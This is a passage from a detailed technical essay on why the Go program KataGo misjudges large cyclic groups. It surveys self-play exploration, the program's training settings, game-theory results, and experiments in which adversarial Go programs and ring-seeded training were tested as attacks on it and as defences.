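An example with invented numbers shows how stable this can be. Suppose White could certainly capture a black ring worth 100 points, but the network gives the ring a 99 percent chance of living. A failed attack loses White 10 points in wasted moves, so the network estimates White's expected gain from attacking as 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 10 = −8.9 points. A protective move loses Black 5 points and seems to save only 0.01 × 100 = 1 point. Both players therefore play elsewhere, which would be correct if the network's estimate were right. An opponent who gave the ring a 50 percent chance of living would expect to gain 45 points by attacking, and would attack.

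Game theorists call a situation like this a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it as one in which each player plays a best response to their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct along the path that play takes. Beliefs about positions off the path can be wrong, since the players never reach those positions and so never see evidence against their beliefs. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each strategy is a best response to what the others would actually do.

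Levine and Fudenberg's model fits KataGo only loosely. Its players hold beliefs about each other's moves, while KataGo's network estimates who will win. These are closely related, since a position's value depends on how both sides would continue. But self-play does not settle into a fixed pattern, because the network keeps changing and the program adds random variation. Rings are not entirely absent from self-play either, since even a very low rate would put some in KataGo's millions of games. The attack on the ring is the main thing self-play leaves untested.

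It is unsafe to assume that an opponent's occasional odd moves will correct such errors. Game theorists define a stricter condition, consistency, under which a player's beliefs must also be right wherever the opponents could take the game by deviating. Fudenberg and Levine claimed that this condition, with some others, guarantees the outcome of a Nash equilibrium, but *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gave a counterexample. The same problem may not arise in a two-player game like Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

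*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* makes the same case about Go programs: "Playing only one opponent identical in strength and reasoning process may discourage exploration". This suggestion rests on elimination, since the study's vision-transformer program also lost to ring attacks, which left self-play as a likely cause. The argument is weak because the study does not rule out a more general fault in deep learning.

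Tony Wang reported that people who study systems of several learning agents consider it "textbook level material" that simple self-play can leave a program open to exploitation. He wrote this in *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a copy of the thread where Wu gave the 0.1 percent estimate.

### KataGo's sources of variety

KataGo does not always play its top-ranked move in self-play. Wu lists many methods for varying the games in the 19-day training run in which KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo. The network that lost to the ring attack came from a later, longer run, whose settings may differ.

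The most direct device is noise in the search. At the current position, the program replaces the network's probability p for each move with

0.75 p + 0.25 η

where η is a random share of the noise, most of which falls on a dozen or so moves. A move that the network would ignore can therefore get a few percent. KataGo then makes sure that any such move it has tried gets at least √(2 p N) visits, where p now includes the noise and N is the total number of visits. With p at 5 percent and 600 visits, that is about eight.

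Eight forced visits to a move can reveal a tactic a few moves deep, but not the capture of a ring fifty moves later, and the same network evaluates the position at the end of every line. If the move does not turn out well, KataGo subtracts the forced visits before training on the search's visit counts. This is sensible because most random moves are bad, but the first move of a ring attack also looks bad, so KataGo subtracts its forced visits too.

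KataGo also turns off the noise on three quarters of its turns, when it runs a quick search instead of a full one. The chance that ten given turns all get a full search is 0.25^10, or about one in a million.

KataGo also adds randomness when it chooses which move to play, but mostly early in the game. It plays each move with probability proportional to the move's visits raised to the power 1/T, and T falls from 0.8 towards 0.2 as the game goes on. Suppose one move has 95 percent of the visits and another has 5 percent. KataGo plays the second move about 2.5 percent of the time at the start of the game, but only about once in 2.5 million times when T is 0.2. On a full-size board, T is close to 0.2 by move 100, around when the adversary usually surrounds the ring.

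The other devices change the start of the game, its conditions or a single move.

| Device | How often | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Opening moves drawn from the network's probabilities, without search | The first 14 moves on average on a full-size board | Less common openings, made of moves the network already considers |
| An odd early move, the best of 3 to 10 random ones | 5 percent of games, about nine moves in on average | Openings that no strong player would choose |
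| Smaller boards | 50 to 62.5 percent of games | Fights in less space, from 9×9 to 18×18 |
| Different superko and suicide rules | Chosen at random for each game | Positions where those rules decide a fight |
| Komi far from the usual 7 points | 5 percent of games | Games in which one side starts well behind |
| Up to three free moves for Black | 5 percent of games | Early black strength, though komi makes up for it in nine cases out of ten |
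| Side branches with an alternative move | 2.5 percent of positions | Replies to an unusual move at any stage |

A side branch comes closest to what a ring attack needs, because it can start in the middle of the game. In about one branch in twenty, KataGo picks the alternative move at random, ignoring the network's preferences. But the branches are short, because KataGo usually stops after searching the new position. It continues a quarter of the branches for one more move, a quarter of those for another, and so on, so only one in 256 gets four extra moves.

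The branches are also a weak test of rings because KataGo does not play them out. Without a result to learn from, it uses them to train the network to predict the search's own estimate of who will win, but not to predict ownership. If the search also misses the danger, a branch that reaches a vulnerable ring will teach the network what it already predicts.

Another rule reduces how much KataGo learns from lopsided games. Once the losing side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5 percent for five turns, KataGo searches less and records fewer positions for training. When that chance is 1 percent, it keeps 28 percent of positions, and near zero it keeps about 10 percent. KataGo is at least that confident of winning for most of an attack game, so a similar self-play game would add few positions from the long build-up to the training data. But unlike AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo, KataGo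 does not resign in self-play, so a late capture can still enter the data.

Apart from supplying some necessary randomness, these devices were mainly meant to make KataGo useful to amateurs, whose games contain handicaps, unusual rules and bad moves by both sides. Wu did not present them as a search for hidden weaknesses and thought their effect on strength was probably limited. The devices do produce unfamiliar positions, but mostly near the start of the game or one step away from ordinary play.

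### Why chance seldom completes a long plan

Suppose an attack needs twenty particular moves in a fixed order, and each has a 5 percent chance of being played. If the moves are independent, the chance of all twenty is 0.05^20, or about 10^-26. Even if the attack could start from each of KataGo's roughly 10^10 training positions, the expected number of completed attacks would be about 10^-16.

This calculation shows why small amounts of noise don't produce a plan, but it greatly understates the chance in a real game, partly because the order of the moves often doesn't matter. If White can fill the twenty points in any order, there are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, ways to do it, and the chance rises to about 2 × 10^-8. With one attempt per game, KataGo's 56.6 million games would then contain about one completed attack.

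The moves also depend on each other. After White has placed some of the stones, several of the remaining moves may be good for ordinary reasons, such as connecting two groups or taking territory. If only three of the twenty moves are surprising, with a 5 percent chance each, and the other seventeen have an 80 percent chance each, the chance that White plays all twenty is 0.05^3 × 0.8^17, or about 3 in a million, which would mean roughly 160 games. An unusual komi or an odd opening could also change the probabilities of many moves at once.

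Dependence between moves can also make the attack less likely. As long as the network rates the ring as safe, it assigns no more value to the tenth move of the encirclement than to the first. It may begin to favour the attack only when the capture is close enough for search to find.

The answer therefore depends on how many of the attacker's moves KataGo would never choose on its own, and nobody appears to have published that number. It would be fairly easy to measure, because the attack games and KataGo's networks are public and a researcher could look up the probability that the network gives to each of the attacker's moves. A handful of very unlikely moves would suggest that self-play came close to finding the attack, but if there were fifty, no reasonable amount of noise would be enough for self-play to find it.

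### What drops out of the training window

KataGo may also have met instructive rings early in training and then discarded them. It trains on a moving window of recent data, whose size in the 19-day run was

window = c · (1 + β · ((N/c)^α − 1) / α)

Here N is the number of training samples so far, c is 250,000, α is 0.75 and β is 0.4. By the end of the run, the window had grown to about 22 million of the 241 million total samples, so KataGo was training on roughly the latest 9 percent of its data.

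The first 250,000 samples came from games that used random numbers in place of the network. According to the formula, the last of these samples left the window after about 640,000 samples, or 0.3 percent of the way through the run. The run also used four sizes of network. Wu trained each larger network from scratch on the data in the window at the time, so the largest cannot have trained on the earliest games.

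Near-random players don't avoid wasteful moves and often let large groups die, so their games might contain more large rings, and more captured ones, than games from later in training. This is a prediction, since nobody appears to have published a count. It could be wrong, because random players may also capture or cut most groups before they can close into a ring. The public archive of KataGo's run from February 2019 would be a good place to check.

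Even if the prediction is right, dropping the games may not have caused the blind spot. In the nine rounds of attack and defence in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, an adversary's data from one round left its training window during the next, yet the later adversaries still beat the earlier victims. A network can evidently keep a skill after the examples are gone, or learn a new one that works as well.

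One adversary in that study opens by passing, which may exploit the difference between early and late training. FAR AI's page *Iterated adversarial training* suggests that the passes could take KataGo outside its usual range of positions, or back towards those of a very early version that sometimes passed at random. It also suggests that passing may simply suit the adversary's strategy of building long groups on the second line.

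### Should self-play have found the attack anyway?

There are theoretical reasons to expect self-play to remove a weakness like this. In 1951, George Brown described fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly plays the best response to the mix of strategies the other has used so far. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues mention results of this kind to support the hope that self-play would make a program robust.

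KataGo's training omits the hardest part of that procedure, which is finding a best response. A player who could find best responses to a network that loses rings would learn to attack its rings in the first round. KataGo instead makes a small improvement to each move, using its own network to judge what is better. Wang and colleagues needed 14 percent as much computing power as KataGo's whole training to find even an approximate best response to one frozen network. The convergence result also describes only the long run, so it does not guarantee that 56.6 million games are enough.

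A second objection comes from the idea that skill in Go is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C, unlike in rock-paper-scissors. In a fully transitive game, a program can keep improving by beating only its latest version. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that games people enjoy have many rock-paper-scissors cycles at middle levels of skill and few near the top. If KataGo is near the top, it should rarely lose to an odd style of play.

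The attack itself is the simplest counterargument. KataGo beats professionals, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. In Czarnecki and colleagues' simplest model, strategies fall into layers, and every strategy beats all those in lower layers. A cycle can then exist only within a single layer, which would put KataGo in the same layer as a novice. Either KataGo is much further from perfect play than its results against people suggest, or the layered model doesn't fit Go. Czarnecki and colleagues treat the layers as a simplification, though, and their looser version, which compares whole clusters of strategies, allows occasional exceptions.

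"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" also provides little evidence about large rings in Go, because its experiments compared search programs of different strengths, with random variations, on a 3×3 board. The smallest solid ring, eight stones around one point, would occupy all of that board except the centre. Even so, the strongest strategies showed some variety. For the full-size board, the paper proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, but these use their stones to signal who they are and then win or lose on purpose, which no strong player does.

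Studies of other games give the idea partial support. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) points out that programs weakened to various levels may not show the range of styles found among people. *JiangJun* (2023) used more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi (Chinese chess) and found the spinning-top shape. It also found non-transitive results among successive versions of an AlphaZero program trained by self-play. A newer version that beats its predecessor may therefore lose to an older one. That is a milder failure than losing to an opponent that novices can beat.

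### Other starting positions and other opponents

If self-play reaches too few positions, one remedy is to start more games from unusual ones. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) describes Go-Exploit, which starts self-play games from an archive of earlier positions. It learned still more efficiently when combined with KataGo's random variation in the amount of search or its forced visits. These tests measured how fast the program improved, not how well it played against an opponent trained to beat it.

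Starting games from saved positions can make a program far more likely to complete a long plan. If a plan has twenty steps, each with a 5 percent chance, a program that saves its progress after each step needs about 20 tries per step, or 400 in all, instead of 10^26. But it is hard to know which positions to save. A human can choose them, as Wu did when seeding KataGo's games with rings, but an automatic rule needs some sign that a position is worth revisiting.

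*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a chess program that started about half of its self-play games from archived positions with interesting alternatives still to try. Training also favoured positions where search had substantially changed the network's preferences. The program started from random weights and became very strong after 2.5 days on eight graphics processors, but Braun does not credit the gain to any single choice. In Go, favouring positions where search changes the network's preferences might single out endangered cyclic groups only late, because KataGo's search often agrees with its network until just before the capture.

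The other remedy is to train against a population of different opponents. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that if a population covers all the styles in one of their clusters, any new strategy that beats every member belongs to a stronger cluster. In their experiments, training with small populations cycled through strategies, while training with populations above a critical size reached the best strategy in almost all cases. There is no simple way to find that size for Go without working through the whole game.

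*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested a population close to the smallest possible, with KataGo training against one frozen adversary at a time. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18 percent of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. At 256 visits, it soon won more than 95 percent of games against each adversary it trained with. But the last adversary, which trained against the final network, still won 42 percent of games when that network used 65,536 visits. A variety of opponents may work better than one at a time, but finding the attacks had already taken 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them.

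The study suggests two broader methods. PSRO builds a set of strategies by repeatedly training a new one to beat a mixture of the old ones. DeepNash aims directly for a Nash equilibrium and has worked in Stratego, a board game with a far larger game tree than Go's. Nobody appears to have published a test of either method on full-size Go at KataGo's strength.

Using old versions of KataGo as training opponents would take little extra computing power, but they would probably be poor opponents because they are likely to share the same misjudgment. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, trained against "exploiters", opponents trained to find weaknesses in the other players. Training seven exploiters for KataGo, each with as much computing power as the ring adversary, would take about as much computing power as KataGo's entire training.

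## Whether rarity explains the blind spot

Rarity alone does not explain why KataGo misjudges large rings, because adding rings to its training has not cured the error. KataGo's developers have added them since December 2022, and a separate research team trained a version of KataGo with a far higher share of rings. Both defences stopped the attacks they were built against, but retrained adversaries then beat both with different rings. Rarity can explain why ordinary self-play never corrected the error. Why the error persists after so many added examples depends on how the network judges groups and how well it generalizes from one ring to others.

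### Counting liberties round a loop

Wu's explanation starts with KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in layers. In each layer, a point takes in information only from itself and the eight points around it. Information from the far end of a group therefore has to pass from neighbour to neighbour over dozens of layers, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. Each layer has to learn its part in passing the information along, and training keeps whatever improves the predictions.

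A network like this could count liberties by passing running totals along the stones of a group. If a stone has one liberty of its own and receives a total of three from its eastern neighbour, it passes a total of four to its western neighbour. A separate total travels in the other direction. If the group is a line, or branches like a tree, every total is complete once it has travelled from the end of the group.

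To see what happens in a ring, number its stones in order and let l(i) be the number of liberties next to stone i. If totals travel in one direction, the total at stone i after t steps is

l(i) + l(i − 1) + l(i − 2) + ... + l(i − t + 1)

In a line of stones, these terms end at the first stone. In a ring, they repeat after each full lap, so a 16-stone ring with four liberties gives a total of 4 after 16 steps, 8 after 32 and 12 after 48. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 80 convolutional layers, in 40 blocks of two, enough for five laps of this ring.

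To count liberties correctly, the network would have to record where each liberty came from, or which stones a total had already passed through. Wu thinks this would be harder to learn and use more of the network's capacity, so it isn't worth learning while large rings are so rare. Small rings cause no trouble, because a few layers can cover the whole shape.

A commenter objected that Wu's explanation must be incomplete, since KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supported his explanation. He argued that the ring must be the deciding factor, because KataGo handles inside liberties well until a large ring is present.

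A more serious difficulty is that KataGo often still predicts with confidence that a solid ring close to capture will survive, even though its input marks all chains with three liberties or fewer. If Wu is right, the repeated counting must also distort something the input does not supply, such as the ring's eyes or the liberties of other chains in the group.

### Breaking the ring

The best evidence that the loop itself causes the error comes from pairs of nearly identical positions. In Wu's crosscut test, KataGo misjudged only the closed rings, and it did so whether most of their liberties were outside or shared with the group inside.

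Wang and colleagues made similar pairs of positions. One pair came from a game a team member had played against KataGo, and changing the colour of a single stone opened the ring. The change moved the score by at most one point and did not affect any group's liberties or chance of living, or the best next move. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two positions very differently. A position the team built by hand, with few moves left to play, gave the same result.

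The clearest published numbers come from another program, the vision transformer in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* The test position was an 11×11 board with a ring, and Black was winning. At 512 visits, the program put White's chance of winning at 79.9 percent, averaged over ten trials. Swapping one stone to break the ring lowered that estimate to 1.7 percent. With the ring intact, increasing the search to 2,048 visits lowered it to 6.5 percent.

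Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside KataGo. They compared nine versions of the network, two of them trained on seeded rings, on a position with a doomed ring. The internal signals of the newest version and the attacked version were similar up to about layer 11 and clearly different from about layer 21 onward. At layer 26, the signals that differed most between these two versions were also the ones that changed when the team broke the ring.

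This does not show that those signals cause the mistake. They changed across the whole board, and their sign depended on whose turn it was, as expected if they track which side is ahead. Such signals would change whenever KataGo's prediction of the winner changed, whatever the reason. But they also responded weakly when the team opened a living ring, which did not affect who was winning. Altering the signals and checking whether KataGo then evaluates the ring correctly would test this directly, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

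### Adding rings to KataGo's training

Seeding worked well against the original adversary. That adversary won all 50 of its games against the last 60-block network from before the seeding, with the network using 200 visits. It won none of 400 games against a network of the same size from May 2023, after five months of seeding, with the network using 1,600 visits. This puts its true win rate against the May network at that setting below about 0.75 percent. Even without search, the May network lost only 118 of 2,000 games, or 5.9 percent, so its evaluation of these rings had improved and search did not account for all of the gain.

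Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against seeded networks. This took about 1,155 GPU-days (days of work by one V100, a data-centre chip), roughly half as much as the original attack. The retrained adversary won 47 percent of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but in a sample game the ring was in the middle of one side instead of in a corner. The adversary also became more specialised, and its win rate against the original, unseeded KataGo fell from 97 to 56 percent.

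*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* repeated the test on two later networks. The number of seeded games in each network's training data can be estimated from the amount of data added since the seeding began, assuming 50 rows per game and a seeded share of 0.08 to 0.3 percent.

| KataGo network | Estimated seeded games | Retrained adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate against deeper search |
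|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,000 to 16,000 | 47 percent | 17.5 percent at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 14,000 to 52,000 | 65 percent | 27 percent at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 20,000 to 76,000 | 75 percent | 56 percent at 65,536 visits |

The adversaries did better against the later networks, even though those networks had trained on more rings. Each row involves a different adversary with a different training history, so the results don't show that seeding made KataGo worse. But they also give no sign that a few years of seeding at this rate would remove the blind spot.

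The adversary that beat the December network built almost the same shape inside the ring every time. The researchers suspect that seeding had left fewer ways to attack, forcing the adversary into a narrower one. In February 2024, Wu added this adversary's positions and some from the gift attack to KataGo's training. The adversary won only 3 percent of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits. KataGo learned to resist it faster than it had the original adversary, perhaps because the attack was so narrow or because earlier seeding had already taught KataGo something about rings.

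The next adversary used a larger, oblong ring. It beat the May 2024 network and older ones, including the December network, which lost 35 percent of games at 65,536 visits. KataGo had therefore been vulnerable to this attack all along, and a year of training on other rings had not fixed that.

That adversary also took surprisingly little compute to train. Wang and colleagues had made slow progress against the May 2023 network, and they roughly extrapolated that reaching a 90 percent win rate would take about 10,000 GPU-days. They thought much more seeding might make exploiting KataGo take too much compute. But in the later study, training started from the same retrained adversary and took only 293 more GPU-days to reach a 75 percent win rate against a network with 4.7 times as much seeding. Slow progress with one kind of ring is therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to find another.

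### Training on far more rings

Perhaps a few tenths of a percent is too little. In the nine rounds of attack and defence in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against a ring adversary, which is 225 times the initial seeding share. KataGo learned only from its own moves in those games, so they supplied about 10 percent of the training data. That comes to roughly six million positions over the nine rounds, if KataGo trained on each new position about four times, as it usually does.

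The last adversary still won 59 percent of games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. A low share of attack games in the training data therefore cannot be the only problem.

In the discussion where Wu set out his account, another participant had predicted one way such training could fail. A network that cannot recognise rings in general might learn to defend against them in the top left corner, forget this while learning to defend against them in the top right, and repeat this cycle indefinitely from corner to corner. The final network did not forget in this way. It beat all the earlier adversaries, probably because its training window was large enough to hold the games from every round.

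Each new adversary found a variation the network had not yet learned to handle. The second put a very large group inside the ring, while the seventh and eighth built the inside group around kos. The last used a small diamond of four stones, which KataGo surrounded with a square. The researchers say these differences are subtle to a human player and do not make the attacks noticeably harder to defend against.

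There are signs that the network did learn something general. *Iterated adversarial training* describes two further adversaries trained against the final network without using any of the networks from earlier rounds. One won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096, and the other fell from 91.5 to 5 percent. However, the original adversary became effective against deep search quite suddenly after a long period of slow progress, and the two new ones might have done the same with more training. Their failure at 4,096 visits is therefore only weak evidence that the network had become hard to beat.

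The adversary that had beaten KataGo's December 2023 network won only 5 percent of its games against the final network, which had never trained against it. The last of the nine adversaries won 36 percent of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits. So training against nine varied opponents may protect better than seeding does. But an adversary can also fail against an unfamiliar network because that network plays differently and the position the adversary needs never arises.

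KataGo's losses to opponents it had trained against are harder to explain by a lack of examples. In the last round of training, KataGo played almost a fifth of its games against the eighth adversary, which was frozen. It won about 97 percent of those games using 300 visits a move. With eight visits, it won 49 percent at the start of the round and still only 74 percent at the end.

### Transformers

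Wu attributes the blind spot to a combination of rare examples and a network that passes information only between neighbouring points. Changing the type of network is one way to separate the two. In a transformer, each part of the board can directly use information from any other part within a single layer, so a total doesn't have to be passed from point to point round the ring. In early 2023, Wu said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

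*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* introduces a 16-layer vision transformer that divides the board into squares of 2×2 points and was trained only on its own self-play. The paper estimates that the model reaches the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits. The model won two of three games against professionals, according to FAR AI's page *Vision transformer*.

A retrained ring adversary beat it in 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 percent at 512 visits. In the eight of those games shown on FAR AI's page, the original adversary won by 86.5 to 130.5 points when it captured a ring and lost by 261.5 to 337.5 when it didn't.

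The retrained adversary also won on 13×13 boards, where rings are smaller, and the one-stone test showed the same mistake on an 11×11 board. These results count against the objection that 16 layers are too few to analyse a shape that spans a large board, though the researchers accept that a much deeper transformer might behave differently.

The result shows that convolutional networks are not the only ones that make this mistake. It does not count against rarity, because examples were still scarce in the transformer's training. That training included none of KataGo's hand-picked starting positions, only the rings that arose in the transformer's own games, and it used less than 3 percent as much computing power as the training of the KataGo network Wang and colleagues attacked. A transformer could also learn to pass totals from neighbour to neighbour, since it doesn't have to use its long-range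 connections to count liberties.

Another experiment suggests that the type of network does matter. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2024) compared two ten-block networks trained on the same million games between strong amateurs on the Tygem server. One was purely convolutional, and the other, ResTNet, had transformer blocks in place of three of the ten convolutional blocks.

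The team tested the networks using 24 games in which the original adversary had faced KataGo. Each test game started with a ring already on the board, and the network had to save the ring and win. The adversary won 70.4 percent of 720 games against the convolutional network and 23.9 percent of 720 against the hybrid.

The team also tested how well each network predicted who would own the ring at the end, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. Always predicting 0, meaning undecided, would give an error of 1. The convolutional network's predictions were therefore usually confident and wrong. The hybrid did no better on average than predicting 0 every time, although it presumably judged some rings correctly and others badly.

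The two networks learned from the same games and had therefore seen the same rings, so rarity alone cannot explain the difference between them. The test probably makes the hybrid look better than it is, though. The 24 positions came from attacks on KataGo, a convolutional program, so they may exploit the weaknesses of such programs particularly well. The 720 games also started from only those 24 positions, which makes them less informative than 720 independent games. The team did not retrain the adversary against the hybrid. KataGo's May 2023 network had looked completely safe at 1,600 visits until Wang and colleagues retrained their adversary.

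The convolutional network made the mistake even though it had learned from human games, in which the two players do not share one network's misjudgement. A network can therefore acquire the mistake without self-play, though self-play may make it harder to correct. This fits the rarity explanation, because weak rings are rare in human games too.

KataGo added support for transformer networks in 2026. A transformer trained on KataGo's games, including the seeded ones, would have both long-range connections and many examples of rings to learn from, a combination that neither of these experiments tested. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a network against a retrained ring adversary.

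### Too many kinds of ring, or too little learned from each

The defences may have failed because rings are so varied that even thousands of examples leave most kinds uncovered, or because the networks had enough examples but did not generalise from them. Wu leans towards the first explanation. Two months into the seeding, he said that there were many distinct tactical cases and that some seemed harder to learn than others.

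The cases multiply quickly. Suppose a ring can be small, medium or large, and can have no eye, a small eye or a large eye. The group inside can be dead, alive or unsettled. Loose connections, eyes that look false but are real, a race to capture an outside group, and a ko can each be present or absent. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 432 kinds. If the ring, the inside group and the outside group can each have five possible liberty counts, there are 54,000. These categories are only an illustration, and some combinations could not occur, but 54,000 is about the total number of seeded games behind the May 2024 network.

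On this reading, the nine rounds of training are weaker evidence against the rarity explanation than they first appear. Ring attacks occurred in 18 percent of KataGo's games, but they came from only nine adversaries, each with its own way of attacking, so the many rings were of only a few kinds.

However, ordinary fights between large groups vary just as much as rings do, and KataGo handles those fights well without having seen each combination. A network that counted every liberty once would not need separate examples for rings with three liberties and rings with four. Variety is an obstacle only if the network learns rings case by case, so the first reading depends on some failure to generalise.

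How rare is too rare therefore depends on the learner. Suppose each ring teaches a network about a fraction g of all the kinds, chosen at random. After n rings, the expected share of kinds that it still misjudges is

(1 − g)^n

A network needs about 160,000 examples to bring the share of kinds not yet covered down to 5 percent if each example covers only one kind in 54,000, but about 300 if each covers one in 100. Retrained adversaries search for the kinds that remain, so even 5 percent may be enough for them to win most games.

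The results fit a small g better than a large one, at least in KataGo's current design. Training on one attack usually protects against that attack and partly against some others, but the next adversary finds a variation that works. The losses at eight visits also suggest that even familiar kinds are hard for the network to learn. KataGo did much better against the same adversary with a little search, so part of the training may have taught it to reach positions where search can find the answer.

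A developer could measure g directly by seeding games with many kinds of ring but leaving out, say, all rings with a ko, and then testing the network, without search, on the kind left out. If it judged those rings correctly, more variety in the seeding would be a promising fix. If it still failed as the number of other kinds grew, the network or the training method would have to change. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

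### How people judge rings

Human players do not need many examples. An amateur who has played 5,000 games would have met about five weak rings if one game in 1,000 contained one, which is Wu's upper limit. At 0.005 percent, close to the rate of listed cases in professional games, the amateur would have only about a one in four chance of having met any. At the same rates, KataGo would have met between 2,800 and 56,600 before Wang and colleagues attacked it.

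According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, amateurs can nevertheless nearly always defend against the attacks, by a standard in which an all-knowing observer chooses when a person takes over from the program. The person must then find a good move deliberately, without hindsight. This is easier than playing the whole game alone, because the observer has already picked out the moment that matters.

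Capturing the inside group, the defence the study suggests, does not always save the ring. In one game on FAR AI's page, the vision transformer captured that group at move 255. The adversary then played back into the space and built a new inside group, and by move 283 the ring was lost. A person would also have to use the captured space to make eyes or break out.

People find some rings difficult too. The amateur who resigned in 1998 because he overlooked a false-looking eye thought a group was dead when it could live, which is the opposite of KataGo's mistake. But people can easily count a ring's liberties by following the stones round and stopping where they started. This works for a ring of any size, including one they have never seen.

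Wang and colleagues built another position that a person can solve with a simple rule, although it looks nothing like a normal game. Black has several separate columns of stones and wins by connecting them all, which traps a large white group. If White plays between two of the columns, Black connects those two immediately. Otherwise Black connects any two. When KataGo played both sides, it lost as Black 40 percent of the time. The team guesses that KataGo fails because Black has to follow the rule for many moves without a mistake.
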